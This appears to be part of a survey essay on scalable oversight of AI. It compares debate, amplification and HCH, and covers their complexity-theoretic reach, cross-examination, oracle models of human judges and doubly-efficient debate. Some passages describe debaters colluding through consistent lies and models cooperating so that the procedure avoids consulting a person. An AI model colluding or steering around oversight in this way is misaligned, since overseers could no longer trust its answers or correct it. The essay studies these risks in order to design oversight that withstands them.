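*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes a scheme in which critiques are themselves critiqued. It resembles debate more than task decomposition because it follows one line of criticism in depth before exploring others. Unlike debate, it isn't zero-sum, and the judge can reject both sides instead of having to name a winner when both are wrong. But the critic no longer gains automatically from a flaw in the answer, so some other part of the training has to give it an incentive to look for the decisive flaw.

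Debate becomes more like amplification when the debaters train partly on statements that people wrote, which give Bob examples of objections that people find reasonable. If he learned only from these statements, he would raise only the objections that people raise, and debate would miss the same problems as amplification with a human questioner. The advantage of an opponent therefore comes from the part of training in which Bob is rewarded for winning.

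### Hubinger's 2020 hybrid

Hubinger's 2020 proposal for a debate between two copies of an amplified system, described above, mixes the two kinds of training directly. Its starting point is that amplification can benefit from an additional reinforcement-learning objective, and debate already supplies one. As *Synthesizing amplification and debate* sets out the procedure, one round of training goes as follows:

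1. The system samples a question.
2. The amplified system gives an argument, including what it thinks the answer is. The record keeps this argument together with a trace of how the system produced it, so that the other side can inspect the trace with transparency tools.
3. The amplified system judges whether the latest argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, the other side makes the next argument.
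4. When the debate ends, the amplified system decides whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
5. The model trains on the result of the debate, on the distance between its own outputs and those of the amplified system, and on a penalty for behaviour that an overseer predicts would be catastrophic.

The designer can weight the debate reward against the imitation target, treat imitation as a minimum standard while the model maximises the reward, or include imitation in the reward. Hubinger hoped this would combine amplification's target with debate's ability to produce arguments that people wouldn't have thought of. If amplification works well, its first answer should usually be enough to end the debate; otherwise, the debate should continue.

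The stopping rule is a weak point because the debate continues only if the amplified system notices something lacking in an answer. If "Alaska" looks good enough to it, the opponent never gets to say "Bali". A bad answer at a leaf deep in the tree has the same effect, since the answer at the top looks fine to a person who trusts the subanswers. The opponent is therefore missing in exactly the cases that motivated Christiano's argument. Requiring at least one reply before the debate can stop would fix this, but it would make every round partly a debate.

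One reader also pointed out that a weak model might never give an answer that counts as sufficient, so the debate might not end. The same reader doubted that the rewards would teach the model to argue against itself, because a model that gives the convincing answer is rewarded whether it speaks at an odd or an even step.

The hybrid is better described as a range of settings between amplification and debate than as a third scheme. Its parts all come from those two methods, and it adds a way to change the mixture during training. Hubinger mostly wanted it to end up as amplification, so debate serves as a temporary aid to training. To judge whether the hybrid's answers were trustworthy, someone would still need to know how large a role the opponent kept and whether it got to speak when it mattered.

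### What the opponent has to know and want

Christiano's argument assumes that the opponent knows where the error is, or can find it. Having one model play both sides makes this more likely, and Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally. It should then be trivial for Bob to discover an intentional lie by Alice, although he may still be unable to refute it. Neither measure helps when Alice makes an honest mistake that Bob shares, or when both know that an argument is wrong but can't find the error.

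More recent protocols therefore require less of the person or model that chooses the branch. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Alice choose instead of Bob. She breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob only gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks the subclaim to debate next and has to say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If neither player can find a flaw, Alice can't fault Bob's probabilities, so he wins, whereas she would have won under the original rules.

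In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let Bob choose at random. They consider a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim, even if he doesn't know which papers Alice is wrong about.

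A tree with six such levels has about 941 billion leaves, but one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 4,096. About 12,300 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. That is far more than the one debate a fully informed opponent needs, but still far less work than searching the whole tree.

The method relies on Alice's false claim having many false parts. If she says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, a single bad paper can overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him object that her case is too sensitive, and she loses. The log file is an extreme case, because one line out of a million decides the answer. Bob can choose at random, instead of knowing which branch is flawed, only when the answer doesn't depend on one particular leaf. Christiano's argument is strongest when the answer does depend on one.

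The opponent must also have an incentive to reveal the error, which is why Irving and colleagues keep the game zero-sum. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so Alice and Bob could collude by telling lies that fit together. Hubinger saw a similar risk in his adversarial version of amplification. If the main model and the adversary had goals that differed from their training objectives, they could cooperate to make it very unlikely that the procedure ever consults a person about a particular question.

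A zero-sum reward gives Bob a motive to point out his opponent's errors, but he may lose the skill. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because neither tells them any more, and then lose for a while to a debater that has gone back to lying. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but isn't guaranteed to. Even a skilled Bob is rewarded for winning, so he steers towards a real error only if that gives him the best chance with the judge. If the judge is easier to mislead on another branch, he has the same incentive to choose that one.

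## Can the two schemes answer the same questions in theory?

The case for an opponent depends on how skilled the debaters are and how easily a clever argument misleads the judge. Irving and colleagues also considered an idealised setting where the judge never makes a mistake and both models play perfectly, so the schemes can differ only in which problems they can solve. They expected debate and amplification to have about the same power in this setting. Proofs from 2020 complicate that comparison by showing that a scheme's power depends on how long its messages and chains of questions can be.

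### Five classes of problems

Complexity theory groups problems by how fast the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with n, the length of the input. The problems are mostly yes-or-no questions that can be asked for inputs of any size, such as whether any route through a list of towns is shorter than a given distance. When n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps (polynomial growth) needs one million, which is manageable, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps (exponential growth) needs about 10³⁰, which is not.

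A complexity class is a set of problems that a computer can solve with a given kind and amount of resources. Five classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a number with n digits is prime.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed route, even if finding the route is hard.
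- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the primes below 2ⁿ needs little memory, because the computer can test the numbers one at a time and keep a running total.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. In that time it can also fill an exponential amount of memory.
- NEXP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long.

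Each class contains the one before it. PSPACE lies inside EXP, for example, because a machine with m bits of memory has only 2ᵐ possible states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would loop forever, so it must finish within 2ᵐ steps.

### What it means to access a class

In these proofs, H is a polynomial-time algorithm that never makes mistakes. More recent work, such as that of Li and colleagues, instead represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers queries in one step. The models have unlimited computing power, so only the training signal can limit them.

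Hubinger's July 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extended this setup from debate to other schemes. H can consult the model during training, and each consultation counts as a single step. A scheme accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answer. An optimal model plays perfectly in debate, and in amplification it exactly matches the answers H would give with the model's help.

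H may use a different strategy for each problem and doesn't have to be able to check the final answer. H trusts the answer because the model is optimal. The simplest scheme, in which a model copies H's unaided answers, accesses only P, since a perfect copy of H can't do more than H.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues build up to debate by adding one statement at a time. If H answers a question q alone, the class of questions H can answer is P. If a model may offer evidence x for H to check, the answer is "yes" when H accepts some x, and the class is NP. If Alice offers x and Bob may reply with y, Alice can win only if there is an x for which H sides with her whatever y Bob gives.

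Each further statement adds another "there exists" for Alice or another "for all" for Bob:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover exactly the problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues take this from a textbook theorem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, sketch a proof that works by halving, like the debate about primes:

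1. Take a machine that solves the problem with m bits of memory, where m is polynomial in the length of the question. It finishes within 2ᵐ steps.
2. Alice claims that the machine starts in the state given by the question and is in the "yes" state after 2ᵐ steps. (Once it has an answer, it stays put.)
3. Alice states the contents of the memory at the halfway point.
4. Bob picks the half of the run that he thinks is false, and Alice gives the halfway point of that half.
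5. After m rounds they are arguing about a single step, which H checks against the machine's rules.

As with the primes, if Alice's claim is false, Bob can always pick a false half, until H sees an illegal step. If it is true, Alice can split it into two true halves. She can therefore defend "yes" only when the machine answers "yes", and does better to claim "no" when it answers "no". For a machine with 100 bits of memory, debating a run of up to 10³⁰ steps takes 100 rounds.

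Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for simulating a physical process over an exponential number of steps, as long as its state at any moment can be described briefly. It works only if the process is deterministic. With random noise, a dishonest Alice could choose the noise so that every step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely improbable.

Debates of polynomial length can't answer questions outside PSPACE. As Barnes and colleagues explain, a computer can work out who wins any such debate by trying every move in turn and backtracking. It only has to store the line of play it is exploring, which is no longer than one transcript.

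H doesn't need to read the whole transcript. In a protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors, Alice writes out every logical step of H's own computation, and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow. H reads the position Bob gives, Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. If H's computation has a million steps, the position takes about 20 bits and the values take three. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the machine also receives some fixed advice for each input length.

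### Games and recursion

Irving and colleagues match amplification to a second description of PSPACE, as the class of problems that a recursion of polynomial depth can solve. These are the same problems that a game of polynomial length can decide. A recursion breaks a problem into smaller versions of itself, as HCH does. The resulting tree may have exponentially many nodes, but a computer can work through the branches one at a time and remember only the path from the root to the current node.

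The shuffle task from the amplification experiments has this form. To find where a machine will be after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, H asks one copy of X for the machine's state after 2⁹⁹ steps, then gives that state to another copy, which works out the state 2⁹⁹ steps later. The tree is 100 levels deep, and the debate about the same machine lasts 100 rounds.

The match requires the recursion to have polynomial depth. HCH has no limit on its depth, and Hubinger's results depend on that.

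### Weak HCH, from PSPACE to EXP

Hubinger describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, where the model M answers every question q exactly as H would with M's help, so M(q) = H(q, M). H therefore only needs a strategy that gives a correct answer to a question whenever the answers to its subquestions are correct.

Hubinger's strategies simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a current state. At each step, fixed rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and the next state, based on the current state and the symbol under the head.

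His first proof showed that weak HCH, in which copies exchange only short messages, accesses PSPACE. Each question contains a Turing machine's state, the symbol under the head and everything on the tape to its left and right. H works out one step. If the machine has accepted or rejected the input, H says so. Otherwise H passes the new state and tape to M and repeats M's answer. The tree is a single chain with one question for each step the machine takes. The last question in the chain is easy, and each earlier answer is correct if the one after it is.

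The whole tape has to fit in one message, which limits this strategy to machines with polynomial memory. A reader of the post pointed out a way around the limit, and Hubinger, who had been working on a similar argument, published a revised proof six days after the first. In the new strategy no message ever contains the tape. H asks about one cell at a time:

- What state is the machine in after step i, and what symbol is under its head?
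- What symbol is j cells from the head after step i?

To answer the first kind of question, H asks three questions about step i − 1: what were the state and the symbol under the head, what symbol was one cell to the left, and what symbol was one cell to the right? The rules then determine the new state and where the head moves, so H knows which symbol is now under the head.

Suppose that after step 6 the machine is in state A, with a 0 under the head, a 1 to its left and a 0 to its right. Its rule for this case is to write 1, move right and enter state B, so after step 7 it is in state B with a 0 under the head. If someone asks H for the symbol one cell to the left of the head after step 7, H works out that the machine has just written a 1 there. The symbol one cell to the right was two cells to the right of the head after step 6, so H asks M for it.

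Each question about step i leads to questions about step i − 1, and so on back to step 0, where H can read the answers off the input. To solve the original problem, H asks for the state after the last possible step. A machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps may use up to 2¹⁰⁰ cells, too many to list in a message, but a question only needs to include the numbers i and j, which are about 100 binary digits long. The same strategy works for any machine that runs in exponential time, so weak HCH accesses EXP.

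### Where the gap comes from

On these results, weak HCH reaches EXP and debate only PSPACE. The gap comes from a difference in length and doesn't show that cooperation is more powerful than competition. The new strategy goes back through the computation one step at a time, so its chain of questions can be 10³⁰ levels deep, while a debate has only a polynomial number of rounds. Alice can't shorten the chain by halving it, because she would have to state the entire tape at the halfway point.

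A much older theorem, from *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981), confirms this. The paper studies Turing machines that can branch in two ways. In an "existential" state, the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts. In a "universal" state, it accepts only if all of them do. Existential states correspond to Alice's moves, because she needs only one good statement, and universal states correspond to Bob's, because she has to survive every reply he could make. *Alternation* proves that such machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE if they have polynomial time, and exactly those in EXP if they have polynomial memory but no limit on time.

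Debate has polynomial length, so it corresponds to the machine with polynomial time. Weak HCH corresponds to the machine with polynomial memory, because each message is short but the chain of messages can be any length.

The proof by Chandra and colleagues that polynomial memory is enough for EXP also goes backwards through the computation. To check that a cell holds a given symbol after step t, the machine guesses four neighbouring symbols after step t − 1, checks that they would produce that symbol, and picks one of the four to check in the same way. It has to store only the step, the position and the symbol. In a debate, Alice would supply the four symbols and Bob would pick the one to challenge.

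Debate would therefore reach EXP too, if it could last for exponentially many rounds and H needed to look only at the latest claim. An HCH with only polynomially many levels reaches only PSPACE. Under the same limits on length, the two schemes have the same power, as Irving and colleagues expected. Weak HCH cannot go beyond EXP if messages stay within a fixed polynomial length and every chain of questions ends, because there are then only exponentially many possible questions, and a computer with exponential time could list them all and fill in the answers.

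Board games show the same effect. Deciding who can force a win in Go is a PSPACE problem if the number of turns is limited to a polynomial in the board size. Chandra and colleagues mention two-player games where deciding this requires exponential time.

The extra depth would help little in training. X can learn the answers about one step only after learning those about the previous step, so a run of 10³⁰ steps would need about 10³⁰ successive improvements. The halving strategy needs about 100 levels for the same run and stays within PSPACE.

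### Strong HCH and pointers

Strong HCH removes the limit on message length, because a copy can pass on a pointer instead of the text itself. Hubinger's proof for strong HCH uses his first strategy, except that H no longer copies the tape into each question. Instead, the tape is stored as two linked lists, one running left from the head and one running right. Each entry holds a symbol and a pointer to the next entry. H opens one entry, works out one step and passes on pointers to the updated lists.

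Simulating a step now takes H the same small effort however long the tape is, apart from copying out the original problem. The strategy therefore works for every Turing machine that eventually halts. Strong HCH accesses all decidable problems, meaning every yes-or-no problem that some program always eventually answers correctly. It leaves out only problems that no program can solve, such as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

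This works only if the pointers are reliable. H never sees more than a few entries of the tape, so if the stored text could change between questions, the answers would no longer describe a single computation.

### How cross-examination forces a commitment

Ordinary debate works poorly when a problem involves something too large to describe to the judge. Barnes and colleagues consider a machine that runs for 2ⁿ steps and has more memory than the judge could read. Alice, one of the debaters, falsely claims that it ends in state C. She can give only short, vague descriptions of its state at the start, halfway and at the end.

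In the first round, Bob can find the false half of the run. One halfway state follows from the start and a different one would lead to C, so the two differ in at least one bit. Bob asks Alice for that bit and challenges whichever half her answer makes false. A round or two later, the descriptions at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many halfway states may fit an interpretation of the start, and exponentially many may fit an interpretation of the end, even if none fits both. Bob then can't find the false half with a polynomial number of questions, because Alice can choose her interpretation to suit whichever half he attacks.

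Cross-examination fixes this. Bob asks a copy of Alice from the beginning of the game for a particular bit of the machine's memory at a particular time. There are two possibilities:

- The copies mostly give the same answer to each such question. Alice has then committed herself to a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. Since the record ends in the wrong state, one of its steps must be wrong. Bob knows what she would answer, because both debaters are copies of the same model, and he can steer the debate to that step. If Alice then changes one of the few bits involved, he asks the copies for it several times and quotes one that contradicts her.
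- The copies contradict each other. Bob then quotes the contradiction to the judge.

With this rule, debate accesses NEXP. The record that Alice commits to can be exponentially long and can include a proof that she has chosen freely, while the judge sees only the place where Bob says it fails. (Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors also use the word "cross-examination", but for the simpler move in which Bob points to a bad step in a computation that Alice has written out.)

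Amplification doesn't need such a rule. When H asks X for the symbol under the head after step 6, X isn't told what the answer is for, and a fixed model gives the same answer each time. The equation M(q) = H(q, M) describes one consistent set of answers, and the proof that weak HCH reaches EXP assumes this. Cross-examination gives a debater the independence from context that Christiano considered the main difference between amplification and debate.

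The two schemes still differ in how answers are produced. In weak HCH, H calculates each answer from other answers, starting with the input. In debate, Alice can choose her whole set of answers at once, including a proof that nobody knows how to calculate step by step. This free choice raises the power of debate with cross-examination from EXP to NEXP.

Barnes and colleagues introduced the rule because debates between people about physics had the same problem with ambiguous wording as the debate about primes "between 5 and 10". In a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, the dishonest debater could switch between counting and not counting the air in "the iceberg's displacement".

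People can't be copied, so the team designed substitutes. In one version, each side has two people, one of whom leaves the room before the debate starts. If Alice's opponents suspect that she has shifted her meaning, her partner comes back, reads the debate only up to the disputed point and answers the same question she did. Her side loses if the opponents' returning partner can tell which answer came from the person who hadn't seen the rest of the debate.

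The rule may also undermine the assumption of optimal play. It rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they choose different moves. They suspected the game has no equilibrium. If so, the NEXP result describes a point where training could never settle.

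### The revised table

With the revised proofs, the list of schemes and classes looks like this:

| Class | Schemes that access it | What sets the scheme's reach |
|---|---|---|
| P | Imitating H without help | H's own computing time |
| PSPACE | Debate | The number of rounds |
| EXP | Amplification with weak HCH, recursive reward modelling, market making | The length of each message |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination | The size of the record that Alice can commit to |
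| All decidable problems | Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers | Only that the computation must end |

In market making, one model predicts what H will conclude, and a second looks for arguments that change the prediction. The result for weak HCH holds whether X imitates H or learns from H's rewards, because H can work out an answer with M's help and reward the model for coming close to it. Recursive reward modelling can use the same method.

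All of Hubinger's results are lower bounds. Each proves that H has at least one good strategy for the class, but a better strategy might handle a larger class. For example, an earlier proof had given recursive reward modelling a lower bound of NP. Hubinger's first post raised it to PSPACE, and six days later he raised it to EXP without changing the scheme.

Some of the rows may also be the same. Nobody has proved that PSPACE and EXP differ, though most specialists believe they do. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP, so P must be smaller than PSPACE, PSPACE smaller than EXP, or both. Goldberg's *Space complexity* gives a similar theorem for memory, which shows that PSPACE is smaller than the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. EXP and NEXP both lie between these two classes, so the theorem doesn't show where between them the difference arises.

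Goldberg also proves that if P equals NP, then EXP equals NEXP. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, so weak HCH, debate and debate with cross-examination could all turn out to have the same theoretical power. Strong HCH is certainly more powerful than all three, since some decidable problems lie outside NEXP.

### Trusting a model that is not optimal

All these results assume optimal models. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that without this assumption, a polynomial-time judge can verify answers from a debate only for problems in NP.

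For instance, the transcript of a debate about primes supports Alice's total only if Bob would have found a false half. Without that assumption, an answer can be verified only if the debaters can produce a complete proof short enough to check, which is the definition of NP. Amplification has the same weakness, because fully checking one of X's answers would mean going through the whole tree.

A reader of Hubinger's post turned this into an objection to all the schemes at once:

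1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, HCH, debate and the other schemes would solve problems outside P.
3. So nobody can build a model that has reached the equilibrium.
4. The arguments that these schemes are safe are about models at equilibrium.
5. So those arguments don't establish that any model we could build is safe.

Step 1 must refer to solving such problems at every size, because ordinary computers can solve small cases. The objection also depends on P and PSPACE being different, as the reader acknowledged.

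Another reader replied that the classes were only an analogy, in which P stands for whatever people can judge and the larger classes stand for what the models could do with that judgement. In those terms, step 1 would mean that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is far less plausible. The reader also pointed out that people don't match P. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although this type of puzzle is among the hardest in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory a problem needs grows with its size, while people have a fixed amount of time and attention.

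The first reader answered that the post seemed to mean the classes literally. Hubinger described his proofs as something like analogies that help show how powerful the proposals are in theory. He agreed that arguments about the equilibrium don't necessarily carry over to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the schemes. He took it to mean that researchers needed guarantees that also hold away from the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues had already called their complexity results "analogies only". They didn't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE, and they wrote that no practical system can reach optimal play.

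The literal reading is hard to defend, since neither the judge nor the models in the proofs resemble real ones. The analogy is stronger for the debate proof than for the HCH proofs. In the debate proof, two players narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also how debate is supposed to work with people. The HCH proofs simulate a Turing machine one cell at a time, and the reader who defended the analogy found them less convincing because nobody expects a trained model to answer questions that way. The effect of the limits in the HCH proofs does carry over, though. Short messages and shallow trees restrict what a scheme can do, and pointers or fixed answers relax the restriction.

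Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, revive the objection in a different form. They doubt that any AI will solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone the hardest cases of problems in PSPACE. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to do so, they think it has probably learned which cases tend to occur in nature. They also point out that there can be a winning strategy that no training process can find.

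To study this, Lechner and colleagues model debate as a learning problem and count how many wrong answers the debaters propose. Questions arrive one at a time. For each, one debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the correct answer, and at the start they know only a set of rules the judge might be using. The researchers found cases in which debaters who try to beat each other never learn to answer correctly, while two who cooperate, choosing arguments so that the verdicts reveal as much as possible, learn after a fixed number of mistakes. In the complexity proofs, both sides know the judge's rule, so this difference can't appear.

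## What changes when the judge is a person and the models have limited computing power?

The proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumes that the judge is a short program and that the debaters have unlimited computing time. But in real training, the judge is a person whose thinking nobody can write down as a program, an honest model has limited computing time, and every human judgement costs money. Since 2023, researchers have looked for protocols that work under these conditions.

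### A person as a black box

A debater can ask a person whether a contract clause is fair, but can't list the steps that led to the answer, because nobody has code for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the models can consult but not look inside. The oracle can also stand for search results, sensor readings or any other source of this kind.

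Nobody knows exactly how a person's answers depend on the questions, so a proof about human judges should work for every possible pattern of answers. Complexity theorists call a black box that answers questions an oracle, and they say that a theorem relativises if it stays true whatever the oracle answers, provided that the debaters and the judge can all query it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which holds that a proof about interaction must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This rule of thumb excludes some of the best-known theorems about checking a powerful computer's answers.

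The oracle's answers also define what is correct, so these theorems can't account for a person's mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead assumes that the person carries out the checks and may get them wrong. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check.

### Why a single model falls short

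In complexity theory, a prover is a powerful party that tries to convince a weaker judge. Debate has two provers with opposite aims. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that a judge who can make random choices can check any answer in PSPACE by questioning only one prover, even if that prover lies.

The method rewrites logic as algebra, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These formulas match the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as 5.

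Suppose a prover claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four combinations of x and y. The judge could check all four, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Instead, they do the following:

1. The prover adds up the formula for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, x + 1.
2. The judge checks that the values of x + 1 at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3.
3. The judge picks a random number for x, say 5, which turns x + 1 into 6.
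4. The prover sends the original formula with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. The judge checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6.
5. The judge picks a random number for y, say 7, which turns 5 − 4y into −23. The judge then works out x + y − xy directly for x = 5 and y = 7, and gets −23 too.

A prover who claimed four combinations would have to send something other than x + 1 in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line and the true one would almost certainly differ at the judge's random number. The prover would then need another false expression in step 4, and the direct calculation in step 5 would almost certainly expose it. With 100 variables, the exchange takes about 100 rounds.

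Step 5 fails if the formula contains a person's judgement. Suppose x is 1 if a contract has a penalty clause and 0 if it doesn't, y does the same for a termination clause, and a person judges whether each version is acceptable. The judge would have to ask the person about a contract where x is 5 and y is 7, and no such contract exists. Relative to a random oracle, interactive proofs with a single prover can't decide every problem in PSPACE, with probability one.

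Debate doesn't need the algebra. Its judge only evaluates statements that the debaters have actually made, so the game stays the same if the judge consults a person along the way. Two competing provers therefore reach PSPACE relative to any oracle. Larger classes follow the same pattern:

| Class | Provers needed if the judge is a known program | Provers needed relative to any oracle |
|---|---|---|
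| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate | Two competing provers who can question copies of each other (cross-examination) |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers with pointers to stored text of any size |

RE contains the problems for which some program eventually confirms every "yes", although it may run forever when the answer is "no". The right-hand column relies on a stronger assumption about behaviour, because its competing provers must play optimally against each other, whereas the provers in the middle column may collude and lie.

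It is an open question whether cooperating provers could reach PSPACE relative to any oracle without going all the way to NEXP. This seems unlikely, as the log file with a million lines illustrates. Suppose several provers all want the judge to believe that no line records a break-in, and the judge has time to check 100 lines. At least one line has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. If the break-in is on that line and the provers behave as they would with a clean log, the judge will almost always believe them. An opponent who wanted the other verdict would point the judge to that line. Cooperation would therefore have to mean something other than arguing for the same verdict.

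### Checking one model under extra conditions

Chen and colleagues build on an impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If a result depends on every oracle answer being right, a judge with a single prover has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues show that a judge can avoid this if either of two conditions holds:

- The computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.
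- The oracle is a polynomial of low degree, like the formulas in the example above.

Their cheapest protocol for robust computations has three steps:

1. The model runs the whole computation, lists every query with its answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. The model proves that the answers in the list lead to the output it claims. This step doesn't involve the oracle, so standard cryptographic methods work.
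3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them against the oracle.

If the claimed output is wrong, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the list is wrong too. With ε = 1%, a judge who checks 200 entries has at most about a 13% chance of missing every wrong one. The number of checks stays at 200 whether the computation uses 100,000 human judgements or 100 million. This guarantee covers only cheating models with polynomial computing time. Other protocols in the paper also work against models with unlimited computing power, but they give the judge more to do.

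If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, one query is enough, because the judge can test the whole list at one random point. Chen and colleagues can turn a database into such a polynomial, but a person can't answer questions at the points between the database's entries.

Debate with human judges therefore depends on robustness. Chen and colleagues consider this a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn isn't very meaningful. They suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust.

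But Chen and colleagues' own main example is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, and that task isn't obviously robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same example and point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Adding readers may not help, because if five people read every line of the log file and the majority decides, three wrong answers out of five million are still enough to hide the break-in. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how robust redundancy can make them.

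*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robustness condition but removes the cryptography. The judge controls the machine that runs the model and can save the model's state, ask about one entry, restore the state and ask about another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. The protocol fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't restore. Guan and colleagues prove that a single model under these rules is as powerful as several provers who can't communicate, and that this also holds relative to an oracle.

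The researchers tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million such guesses. The judge needed only about 80 queries for the largest vote. However, they selected images for which the vote was robust, and they note that a judge could estimate a majority just as efficiently by sampling guesses without a prover. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol uses the expected amount of computation, but not that it helps with a task where the judge needs a prover.

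### Debate with limited computing power

In the original version of debate, Alice may have to know what a machine's memory will contain after 10³⁰ steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider tasks that take T steps, where T is a manageable number for a model but too many for people to check. They call their approach doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge:

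1. Alice writes out all T steps. Wherever a step needs a human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it uses, then checks it with at most one question to a person.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, there must be a first step that doesn't follow from the ones before it. Bob can find it by doing the computation himself and comparing the two versions. If every step is right, Alice wins whichever one Bob picks. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps of computing, or about 20 million when T is one million, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues had only hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but this has now been proved for tasks of this kind when the debaters can predict human judgements.

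For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives Alice a plan: find the studies, drop any with clearly flawed methods, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Alice carries it out and explains why she included or excluded each study. If Bob objects to one exclusion, people judge only whether that study is flawed. The researcher could also ask Alice to devise the plan herself. She would then have to justify it, and Bob could challenge her justification in the same way.

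*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, illustrates what Bob adds with the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office. Moses drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. The post's remedy is to include an equally skilled opponent of Moses in the drafting.

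In this model, only the judge's questions count as human effort. The debaters' calls to the oracle are predictions of what people would say. After training, the debate still takes place but nobody judges it, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

All this requires a complete transcript that people could check step by step. A model that has learned a shortcut may reach its answer in far fewer steps than the transcript would need. Recursive debates that try to use the shortcut can fail when neither side can find the flawed part of an argument.

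Human raters also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to oracles that give each answer with some probability. Alice might predict a 75% chance that a rater will call a study flawed. She and Bob each supply a random number, and the combination determines which answer the computation uses, so neither can control the outcome alone. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks many raters and checks whether about 75% call the study flawed.

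The number of raters depends on how sensitive the computation is, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a constant K. If the probability of every oracle answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" may shift by at most K points. The judge then needs a number of answers proportional to K². That number doesn't depend on T, the number of steps in the task, but the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a task with a million steps.

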